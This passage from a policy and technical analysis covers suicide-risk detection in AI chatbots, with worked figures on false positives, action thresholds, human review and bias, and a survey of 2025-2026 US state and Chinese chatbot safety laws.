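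The provider should use a lower threshold for leaving a rung than for entering it. Similarly, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 so that the boiler does not keep switching on and off.

For example, a provider might move users into a support mode at C-SSRS level 4. Suppose someone's level on successive checks is 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 1 and 1. If support mode ended whenever the level fell below 4, the chatbot would switch modes four times. If it ended only after two checks in a row at level 1 or lower, the chatbot would switch twice. ChatGPT's original routing chose a model for each message, so a similar gap between the thresholds for starting and ending support mode might have prevented abrupt changes of tone.

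The gap also keeps a wrongly flagged user in support mode for longer. That is tolerable if they can keep talking and ask for a review, but the gap is a poor reason to prolong an account suspension. The provider should set a review date for coercive measures and require a new reason to continue them. Some steps cannot be reversed. If the provider mistakenly alerts a relative, it can send a correction, but the relative will still know that the user was talking to a chatbot about suicide.

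## How sure a system must be before it acts

A response that suits the kind and severity of a risk can still be wrong for a particular user, because the system may have flagged that user by mistake. Before acting, a provider needs to know how often its flags are right and how much harm the response does when they are wrong.

### How many flags are right

Four terms describe how well a detection system works:

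- **Sensitivity** is the share of users at risk whom the system flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of users not at risk whom it leaves alone.
- The **base rate** is the share of all users who are at risk.
- The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of flags that are right.

The first three determine the fourth:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

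Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The rate is OpenAI's estimate from October 2025. The user count is a round figure for 2026 (reports put ChatGPT at more than 900 million). The 90% sensitivity and the two specificities in the table are invented.

| | Specificity of 99% | Specificity of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Users at risk | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
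| Correct flags | 1.62 million | 1.62 million |
| False flags | About 12 million | About 1.2 million |
| PPV | 12% | 57% |

A system that wrongly flags only one safe user in a hundred would produce more than seven false flags for every correct one. Even if it caught every user at risk, the share of its flags that are correct (the PPV) would rise only from 12% to 13%.

Published accuracy figures can be misleading when crises are more common in the test than in real use. In *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations*, 98% of a health chatbot's crisis flags were right, but 104 of the 178 test messages were crises. If only 0.15% of messages were crises and the error rates stayed the same, only about 4% of its flags would be right.

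Data from real conversations are rarer. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied Ash, a chatbot for mental health support whose maker employs most of them. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six (1%). A language model judge had flagged all six, but also five harmless conversations, so its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that were correct, was 55%. If only 0.15% of conversations involved these topics, the same error rates would give a PPV of about 15%, with a range of 7% to 33% because of uncertainty about specificity. With only six real cases, the judge's true sensitivity could also be as low as 54%.

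Specificity depends on what the harmless messages are like. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter from Verily, the health technology company where most of them work. The filter's specificity was 99.2% on Verily's own simulated messages, but the harmless ones concerned matters such as appointments and insurance. It fell to 85.9% on a set of mental health messages from the chip maker NVIDIA. At a base rate of 0.15%, the PPV would be about 16% with the first specificity and 1% with the second.

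A general-purpose chatbot receives song lyrics, crime fiction and questions about suicide in the news, so the lower figure may be the better guide. Nelson and colleagues conclude that, because of false alarms, such filters should not be used without people checking the flags.

### The action threshold

A PPV of 12% sounds too low to act on, but that depends on the response. Let *p* be the probability that the user is really at risk. *B* is the benefit of responding if they are, and *C* is the harm of responding if they are not. Doing nothing counts as zero. The average result of responding is then:

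expected value = *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

This is positive when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

That value is the action threshold. To compare two responses, the provider uses the extra benefit and extra harm of the stronger one. The table compares a helpline notice (*B* = 10, *C* = 0.5) with an alert to a relative (*B* = 40, *C* = 20). The point values are invented, and only their relative size matters.

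| Choice | Extra benefit if the flag is right | Extra harm if it is wrong | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice instead of nothing | 10 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Alert instead of notice | 30 | 19.5 | 39.4% |

At 12%, only the notice is justified. It gains about 0.75 points per flag on average, while the alert loses almost 13. The alert becomes better than doing nothing at 33.3%, but the notice remains better than the alert up to 39.4%. A provider should therefore compare each response with the next best one.

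The threshold for an alert also falls as severity rises. If a message hints at a plan for tonight, reaching the user in time might be worth 200 points instead of 40. The threshold would then drop to 9.3%, so a 12% chance would justify an alert. If the user consented by choosing the contact in advance, and this halves the harm of a false alert, the threshold falls from 39.4% to about 24%.

Different responses may also need different detectors. The table compares how two invented detectors would perform per million users, using a base rate of 0.15% and the original values for the notice and the alert.

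| Detector | Correct flags | False flags | Total value of sending notices | Extra value of sending alerts instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (90% sensitivity, 99% specificity) | 1,350 | 9,985 | About 8,500 | About −154,000 |
| Strict (50% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity) | 750 | 999 | About 7,000 | About 3,000 |

The loose detector is better for notices but disastrous for alerts. A provider can usually set separate cut-offs for notices and alerts on the same risk score instead of building two systems.

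### What a second check adds

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact sends an alert only after human review. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the chance that a flag is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after review = odds before review × (0.90 ÷ 0.10)

A positive predictive value of 12% means odds of about 0.135. Multiplying those odds by nine gives 1.22, or a probability of about 55%. That is above the 39.4% threshold, so an alert becomes reasonable, even though the software's result alone would not justify one.

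However, the reviewer rejects a tenth of the real cases that the detector flags, so the two stages together catch 81% of users at risk instead of 90%. The loose detector would also produce 13.6 million flags a week. At ten minutes per flag, about 13,500 reviewers would have to be on duty at all times. A provider can reduce this workload by sending notices automatically and reviewing only flags that might lead to a stronger response.

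The calculation also assumes that the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the software. If both mistake a realistic short story for a real crisis, the second check adds less. If the reviewer confirms more than about 19% of false flags, the PPV after review drops below the alert threshold.

*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-stage system that a telehealth company used to find crises in patients' messages to their clinicians. Of the 102,471 messages sent in one month, 0.55% were real crises, including suicidal thoughts, self-injury, thoughts of killing someone else and domestic violence. A keyword filter came first, and only 5% to 6% of the messages it passed on were crises. A statistical model then narrowed these down, and 66% of the messages it flagged were real crises.

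People still reviewed every flag. A crisis specialist typically saw a message within 8 to 13 minutes, down from an average of more than nine hours before the system. This supports checking in stages, although patients writing to a clinician probably have less reason to send fiction than chatbot users do.

The chatbot can also do a second check by asking the user directly, which is much cheaper than human review. Suppose 60% of flagged users who are at risk say yes when asked about suicidal thoughts, and 2% of the others do (again, invented figures). If the probability of risk starts at 12%, a yes raises it to about 80%. A no lowers it only to about 5%, which is still just above the threshold for a helpline notice, so with these numbers a denial would not be a good reason to withhold the notice.

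A second check can instead look for cases that the first one missed. Stamatis and colleagues report that in 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-injury that Ash's safety classifier had missed. The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. It makes sense to give a mild response, such as a notice, if either check finds a risk, but the provider should usually require both before sending an alert.

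The 12% used so far is an average, and the probability varies from flag to flag. A batch might include an explicit statement of intent from someone who is almost certainly at risk and a line of poetry from someone who almost certainly is not. The provider should apply the threshold to each case, which requires a well-calibrated risk score. For example, about 40% of the users who score 40% should be at risk.

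Many scores are not accurate probabilities. The telehealth model overestimated the probability of a crisis when its score was between 10% and 50%, a range that includes the hypothetical alert threshold. Similarly, the high confidence scores described in the Raine complaint don't necessarily mean that each flag was very likely to be right.

### Predicting a death and recognising distress

Psychiatrists have argued about false positives for decades. In Alex Pokorny's 1983 study, 96.3% of the patients he rated high risk did not die by suicide, and more than half of the suicides were among patients he rated low risk. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) say in *Pokorny's complaint* that later prospective studies have found similar results.

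Larger datasets have not solved the problem of false positives. In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, Belsher and colleagues (2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. For most of the models, 1% or fewer of the people flagged died by suicide. They concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of 53 studies, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) show how much positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who go on to have the predicted outcome) depends on the base rate. The same hypothetical algorithm had a positive predictive value of 0.1% for suicide in the general population, 17% for suicide among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, and 66% for further self-harm in that group. They judged existing algorithms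 too inaccurate either to screen people or to decide who gets treatment.

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, asked how accurate a prediction of suicide risk must be to justify a particular treatment. They simulated American adults with a primary care doctor and offered those predicted to be at high risk either a safety plan with follow-up calls or cognitive behavioural therapy. They counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost health services no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health.

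| Response | Annual cost per person | Reduction in suicide attempts | PPV needed for attempts | PPV needed for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and calls | $96 | 17% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | $1,088 | 53% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The results are consistent with the action threshold. Therapy costs 11 times as much as calls but needs only about twice the PPV, because it prevents more attempts. When Ross and colleagues halved or doubled the population's suicide risk, the required PPV hardly changed. When they halved the effect of the calls, the required PPV for calls doubled to 1.6%.

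Some predictions can be good enough to use, as Ross and colleagues argue, even if most are wrong, as Belsher and colleagues argue. Several existing models exceed the required values. Ross and colleagues point out that American guidelines recommend offering anticoagulants to some heart patients whose annual risk of stroke is only 0.6% to 2%.

*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) makes the same case against rejecting a model because of its PPV alone. Fazel has an interest in the debate because he helped develop a suicide prediction model. He and Seyedsalehi concede that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested whether using any such model improves patients' outcomes.

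The study by Ross and colleagues does not justify alerting relatives at a PPV of 1%. It considered treatments that patients could refuse, and it left out possible harms such as stigma. Its estimates of how well the treatments work came mostly from people who had sought emergency help, often after a suicide attempt, and people whom a computer picks out may benefit less.

Prediction models estimate what will happen over weeks, months or years, whereas a chatbot flag usually concerns the present, such as whether the user is thinking of suicide now. Someone can be in serious danger tonight and survive, so a flag that would count as a false prediction of death may correctly identify distress. The low PPVs in the medical literature therefore do not show that most crisis flags are wrong.

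Even for the same people, the PPV can vary greatly depending on which outcome is being predicted. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, 5.4% of patients with risk scores in the top 5% attempted suicide within 90 days, and 0.26% died by suicide.

In the threshold formula, *p* and *B* have to refer to the same event. If *p* is the chance of a suicide death, *B* can be the value of preventing one. If *p* is the chance that a user has suicidal thoughts now, *B* has to be the average benefit across everyone with such thoughts, most of whom would survive without the response. A provider that combines the probability of distress with the benefit of saving a life will intervene too often.

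### What the formula leaves out

The biggest weakness is that nobody has measured *B* and *C* for most chatbot responses, and modest changes in them can reverse a decision. If a mistaken alert does 40 points of harm instead of 20, the threshold rises from 39.4% to about 57%, and the reviewed flags at 55% no longer pass. A provider should try a range of plausible values for *B* and *C* and be wary of any response that only the optimistic values justify.

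*B* can even be negative, as the Pennsylvania study of involuntary admission suggests for patients whose cases were borderline. If a response harms people who really are at risk, greater certainty that a user is at risk cannot justify it.

The formula also applies to one flag at a time, so it leaves out how a loss of trust affects people who never receive an alert. If news of mistaken alerts led 5% of the 1.8 million users at risk to hide their suicidal thoughts, 90,000 people might not get even a helpline notice. A provider would need to count this harm against the policy as a whole, because no single alert would seem to cause it.

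Some responses help even when the flag is wrong. A lonely user who is not suicidal may be glad to be asked how they are, and may keep a helpline number for later. If a response does no harm to people who aren't at risk, its threshold is zero, so there is little reason to wait for a flag. Nielssen and colleagues similarly recommend that psychiatrists give every patient a good standard of care instead of giving special treatment to those rated high risk. A chatbot provider could do the same by training the model to respond well to all distress and keeping helpline details easy to find.

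This argument weakens as errors repeat. If a system wrongly flagged 1% of safe users each week at random, about 40% of them would see at least one unnecessary notice in a year. In practice, the errors would mostly affect people such as crime writers, who may learn to ignore the notices.

Responses can also be combined. Suppose an alert and a notice together have a benefit of 45 and a harm of 20.5. Adding the notice to the alert is then worthwhile whenever *p* is above 9.1%, so any flag strong enough for an ordinary alert would justify both. The benefit and harm of a combination need their own estimates, though, because the second response may repeat what the first achieved.

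### Unequal errors

A system can be accurate on average and still fail particular groups. A 2021 study led by Yates Coley of Kaiser Permanente Washington examined models that predict suicide from health records, MDedge reported. One model had a sensitivity of 41% for White patients, 7% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 3% for Black patients. Psychiatric News (2021) explained that such models may be less accurate for people with poorer access to health care because they depend on medical records.

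A chatbot usually has no medical records, so it has to detect risk from how people write. *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that detectors built for one language perform poorly with other populations. The Verily filter was tested only in English. Indirect language also leads to missed cases. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models on 1,308 cases and found that they had difficulty recognising suicidal thoughts that the user only implied. Newer models may do better, but one Ash user had a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and the safety classifier did not trigger when the user later wrote only in that code.

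Lower sensitivity and lower specificity cause different kinds of unfairness. The table uses invented error rates for three languages, each with a base rate of 0.15%.

| Language | Sensitivity | Specificity | Users at risk who get no flag | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99% | 10% | 12% |
| B | 45% | 99% | 55% | 6% |
| C | 90% | 97% | 10% | 4% |

In language B, more than half of the users at risk receive no response. In language C, the system flags three times as many safe users as in language A, and the PPV falls below the 4.8% threshold for even a helpline notice. If most users write in language A, an overall accuracy figure would hide both problems.

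A provider can find such gaps only by measuring its errors separately for each language and, where possible, for groups such as teenagers. It needs to review random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, because the cases the system missed are all among the unflagged ones. At a base rate of 0.15%, a sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 at risk, so a reliable estimate for a less common language could require reviewers to read a great many conversations. Until a provider has that estimate, it should be slow to send alerts in that language unless a fluent reviewer has read the conversation.

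## What the law requires

American states and China have begun to require some of these responses. Most of the requirements cover the milder responses, especially reminders and crisis referrals, and many apply only to companion chatbots. The table shows the six laws as of November 2026, when only three had taken effect.

| Law and status | Services covered | Trigger | Required response | Reporting and enforcement |
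|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243: in force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm; three hours of continuing use by a known minor | Crisis referral; reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Annual reports from July 2027; people who suffer injury can sue |
| California, Adam's Law: main duties start July 2027 | Companion chatbots open to under-18s | Age; a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm | Time limits; alert to a parent or a direct link to a crisis line | Independent audits; penalties of up to $15,000 per child; families can sue |
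| New York, Article 47: in force since November 2025 | AI companions | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm; start of use and every three hours | Crisis referral; notice that the chatbot is not human | Attorney general; penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, Article 48: starts January 2027 | AI companions used by under-18s | Age | No flattery, claims to be human or encouragement of secrecy | Attorney general, who can seek damages or a shutdown |
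| Colorado, HB26-1263: starts January 2027 | AI chatbots | Suicidal thoughts or interest in self-harm | Suicide-prevention resources | Reports on how often chatbots flag these |
| China, Interim Measures: in force since 15 July 2026 | Services offering ongoing emotional interaction | Addiction; age | Anti-addiction measures; extra protection for minors and elderly users | Safety assessments |

California's companion chatbot law can apply to general-purpose chatbots. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but this exemption may not cover ChatGPT, because many people also confide in it. New York's Article 47 covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, which describes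 Replika better than ChatGPT.

### Reminders after a set time

California requires operators (the companies providing chatbots) to give reminders at least every three hours, but only to users they know are minors. According to a California State Assembly summary, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to tell every user every three hours that the chatbot was not human.

New York does require this for every user. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires the notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. The notice does not have to mention a break, but in EIN Presswire's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*, Governor Kathy Hochul's office presented it as a way to "interrupt extended use."

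Neither law requires the chatbot to stop after three hours, and California's law doesn't specify how long a pause must be to restart the count.

The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states by late August. Connecticut, Georgia and Washington require notices every hour for minors and every three hours for everyone else. Oregon requires a break reminder for minors every three hours, but most of the other periodic notices only state that the chatbot is not human.

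A federal law could make the rules more uniform. The House of Representatives has passed the KIDS Act, which would require a notice every three hours that the chatbot is not human, but the bill had not become law by late August. State rules for children may survive even if a federal law passes, because the Trump administration asked Congress not to override them, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

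### Duties that depend on age

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. By default, a child will be able to chat for one hour per session and two hours a day in total across all of an operator's companion chatbots. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and its push notifications will also be off by default. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

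The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets no minimum gap between sessions, so a child might be able to start a second hour almost immediately. It also does not explicitly exempt a child who discloses suicidal thoughts just before time runs out, although operators must still provide timely crisis support.

SB 243 requires its reminders only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. Adam's Law closes this loophole by making operators either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that chooses the second option can relax the default settings only for users it knows are adults.

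California might require no break reminders for six months during the change from one law to the other. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's reminders for minors without giving a date for the deletion. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, but the new protections start on 1 July 2027. SB 300, another bill to amend the same section, could change this. It was still before an Assembly committee in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026).

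New York's Article 48, which Governor Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, regulates what a chatbot writes. It bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for under-18s. Some of the bans cover behaviour that can deepen emotional reliance, such as claiming a personal relationship or encouraging a child to keep the conversations secret.

Other bans could hinder a good response to risk. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* describes a ban on asking a minor unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to what they wrote. It also describes a ban on using information about the minor's mental health from an earlier session. A cautious operator might stop its chatbot from asking a teenager who only hints at despair whether they are thinking of suicide. It might also discard records that could reveal a gradual decline over several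 weeks. Adam's Law avoids the second problem, because its restriction on memory does not apply to information needed to keep the child safe.

### Suicidal thoughts and danger to others

California and New York both require chatbot operators to refer adults as well as minors to crisis services. In California, operators must have a protocol that includes referring users who express "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" to a service such as a suicide hotline. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) has a similar rule and also requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect such expressions.

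Adam's Law adds a stronger response for children. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

- notify the parent, if the child's account is linked to a parent's and the alert would not put the child at risk of serious harm;
- give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or a similar helpline.

When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, California's law requires the operator to either alert parents or offer a helpline connection. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, overstates this by reporting that operators will have to alert parents. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable.

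When the operator alerts a parent about a threat, it must also tell the child. The rule on these alerts makes an exception for those that would endanger the child, but the duty to notify a parent after serious self-harm does not repeat that exception.

Adam's Law also limits account closure. After serious self-harm or an alert to a parent, the operator must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years and may not delete the account during that time. This preserves evidence for the family, but the law does not explicitly prohibit suspending the account.

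The crisis duties in California and New York do not cover danger to other people. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to harm someone else, but it does not specify what the operator must do if the child is already planning to harm someone. Gluck and Fryc's tracker has a code for emergency reports to the police, but none of the 16 enacted laws has that code. Under these laws, the company still decides whether to make a report like the one OpenAI did not make before Tumbler Ridge.

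Operators can still face claims under more general laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI for allegedly breaking consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

### China's draft and final rules

China's internet regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), proposed much more intrusive responses in a draft published in December 2025. The draft called for a pop-up suggesting a pause after two hours of continuous use. If a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm, a member of staff had to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers had to collect these contact details when minors and elderly people registered.

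This would have required a human handoff where California and New York require only a referral for adults. At least for minors and elderly users, it would also have avoided the low enrolment that limits Trusted Contact. But users would have had less say in who was told.

The draft covered services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, but the final Measures cover only those whose emotional interaction is ongoing. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists anti-addiction measures and stronger protection for minors and elderly users among the final requirements. Because the text changed, the draft's requirements for a two-hour prompt, human takeover and calls to emergency contacts may no longer apply.

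The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) think the final rules identify vulnerable people too crudely. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, they propose also considering users' mental state. A healthy 70-year-old may need less protection than a 30-year-old in a manic episode. But a provider would have to infer mental state from private conversations, which is much less reliable than checking age.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares China's draft with the New York and California laws. It argues that the American laws let people decide how close they get to a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable within the relationship itself. That contrast is weaker now that Adam's Law and Article 48 restrict emotional reliance among minors, although American adults still have much the same freedom.

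### What the laws leave open

None of the American laws in the table states how likely it must be that a user is at risk before an operator makes a crisis referral. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that New York does not define an "expression" of self-harm or explain what a reasonable protocol involves beyond the referral. An operator could set its detector to catch only explicit statements and argue that its efforts were reasonable.

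The same uncertainty applies to the user who would rather not wake up tomorrow. California requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation but does not name one. An operator that used the C-SSRS, which counts a wish to be dead as ideation, would have good reason to send a helpline referral. A mistaken referral does little harm, so it makes sense to read "suicidal ideation" broadly when deciding whether to send one.

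A broad reading would be riskier for alerts to parents, and "credible and imminent" is a sensible attempt to limit them. But the duty begins only when the operator determines that such a threat exists, which gives companies an incentive not to investigate closely. OpenAI did not report the Tumbler Ridge attacker because it did not find "credible and imminent planning".

The California and New York laws don't specify what should happen after a user declines a referral. All the chatbots in the audit by Nepal and colleagues could probably satisfy the referral duty with their first recommendation, whatever they did after a refusal. A provider might comply even if it referred the same person 100 times and never tried anything else.

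There is also no rule for reducing safeguards after a crisis. Adam's Law specifies how long an operator must keep records, but not when it should end extra checks on a child who has recovered.

The reporting duties will produce some useful numbers but little evidence about whether users are safer. From July 2027, California operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and the state will publish the data. They don't have to report how many users contacted a helpline. The totals will also depend heavily on how each company sets its detector. In the earlier example, the loose detector would lead to about 11,300 notices per million users and the strict one to about 1,700, with the same number of people at risk.

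An earlier version of SB 243 would have required regular independent audits and a count of how often chatbots themselves raised the subject of suicide, according to a California Legislature analysis. In a later version, self-reporting replaced the audits, and the bill lost some support because of its amendments, according to the Legislature's analysis of that version. Colorado will collect a different figure, the number of times a chatbot flags suicidal or self-harm behaviour, according to EIN Presswire's *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill*. If companies counted flags and referrals in the same way, the two states' figures together could show how often a flag led to a referral.

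Adam's Law restores audits for children's use of chatbots. The first are due by January 2029, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, which could leave out many companion apps. Auditors must describe any tests of whether the company's safeguards work. Operators must also check whether samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. Neither requirement makes companies track whether users sleep better, feel less lonely or survive a crisis.

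### The case for simple duties and the case against

A simple duty is easy to check. A regulator can open an account, type a suicidal message and see whether a helpline appears, or leave a conversation running for three hours and look for the notice. Proving that a chatbot misjudged severity is much harder, because even clinicians often disagree about how severe a case is. Clear rules also help people who have been harmed show that an operator broke the law. Under SB 243, they can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

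Minimum standards could make the biggest difference to the worst products. The companion apps tested by Liao and colleagues seldom offered crisis resources even to simulated users with a suicide plan. This suggests that some companies will not provide even these resources voluntarily, though the tests don't show whether the apps comply with American law.

California's legislators present their rules as protections the market has failed to provide. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote the law, argued in *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, that technology companies had put profit ahead of children's safety. OpenAI also supported Adam's Law, and Lecher quotes the company as saying that it combines strong protections with continued access to useful tools.

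California Governor Gavin Newsom preferred limited duties, and in 2025 he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangerous behaviour. In his veto message, he supported the bill's goal but objected to the breadth of its restrictions.

Some critics think that modest rules protect companies more than children. Lori and Avery Schott, whose 18-year-old daughter died by suicide in 2020 after using a chatbot, warned that Colorado's bill would create a "false sense of safety" and feared that it would let the industry regulate itself and shield it from liability (*Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors*, Colorado Politics, 2026). California tries to avoid shielding companies from liability by stating that its duties add to those under other laws, so an operator that has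 shown the required helpline number can still be sued over what its chatbot wrote next.

Businesses object that strict rules may remove useful products. The Business Council of New York State argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the Article 48 bill would hurt students from poorer families who use AI in place of a private tutor. The Council represents employers who would pay for compliance, but its concern is reasonable if companies respond to vague bans by excluding all minors. Gluck told the Associated Press that several of Article 48's categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell ordinary conversation from prohibited behaviour.

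The objection to uniform duties is strongest for timed notices. New York's rule has no exception for moments when the notice might hurt an isolated user, the danger Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn about. A legislature could let operators delay the notice during a crisis and keep the rule easy to check by requiring them to record each delay and the reason for it.
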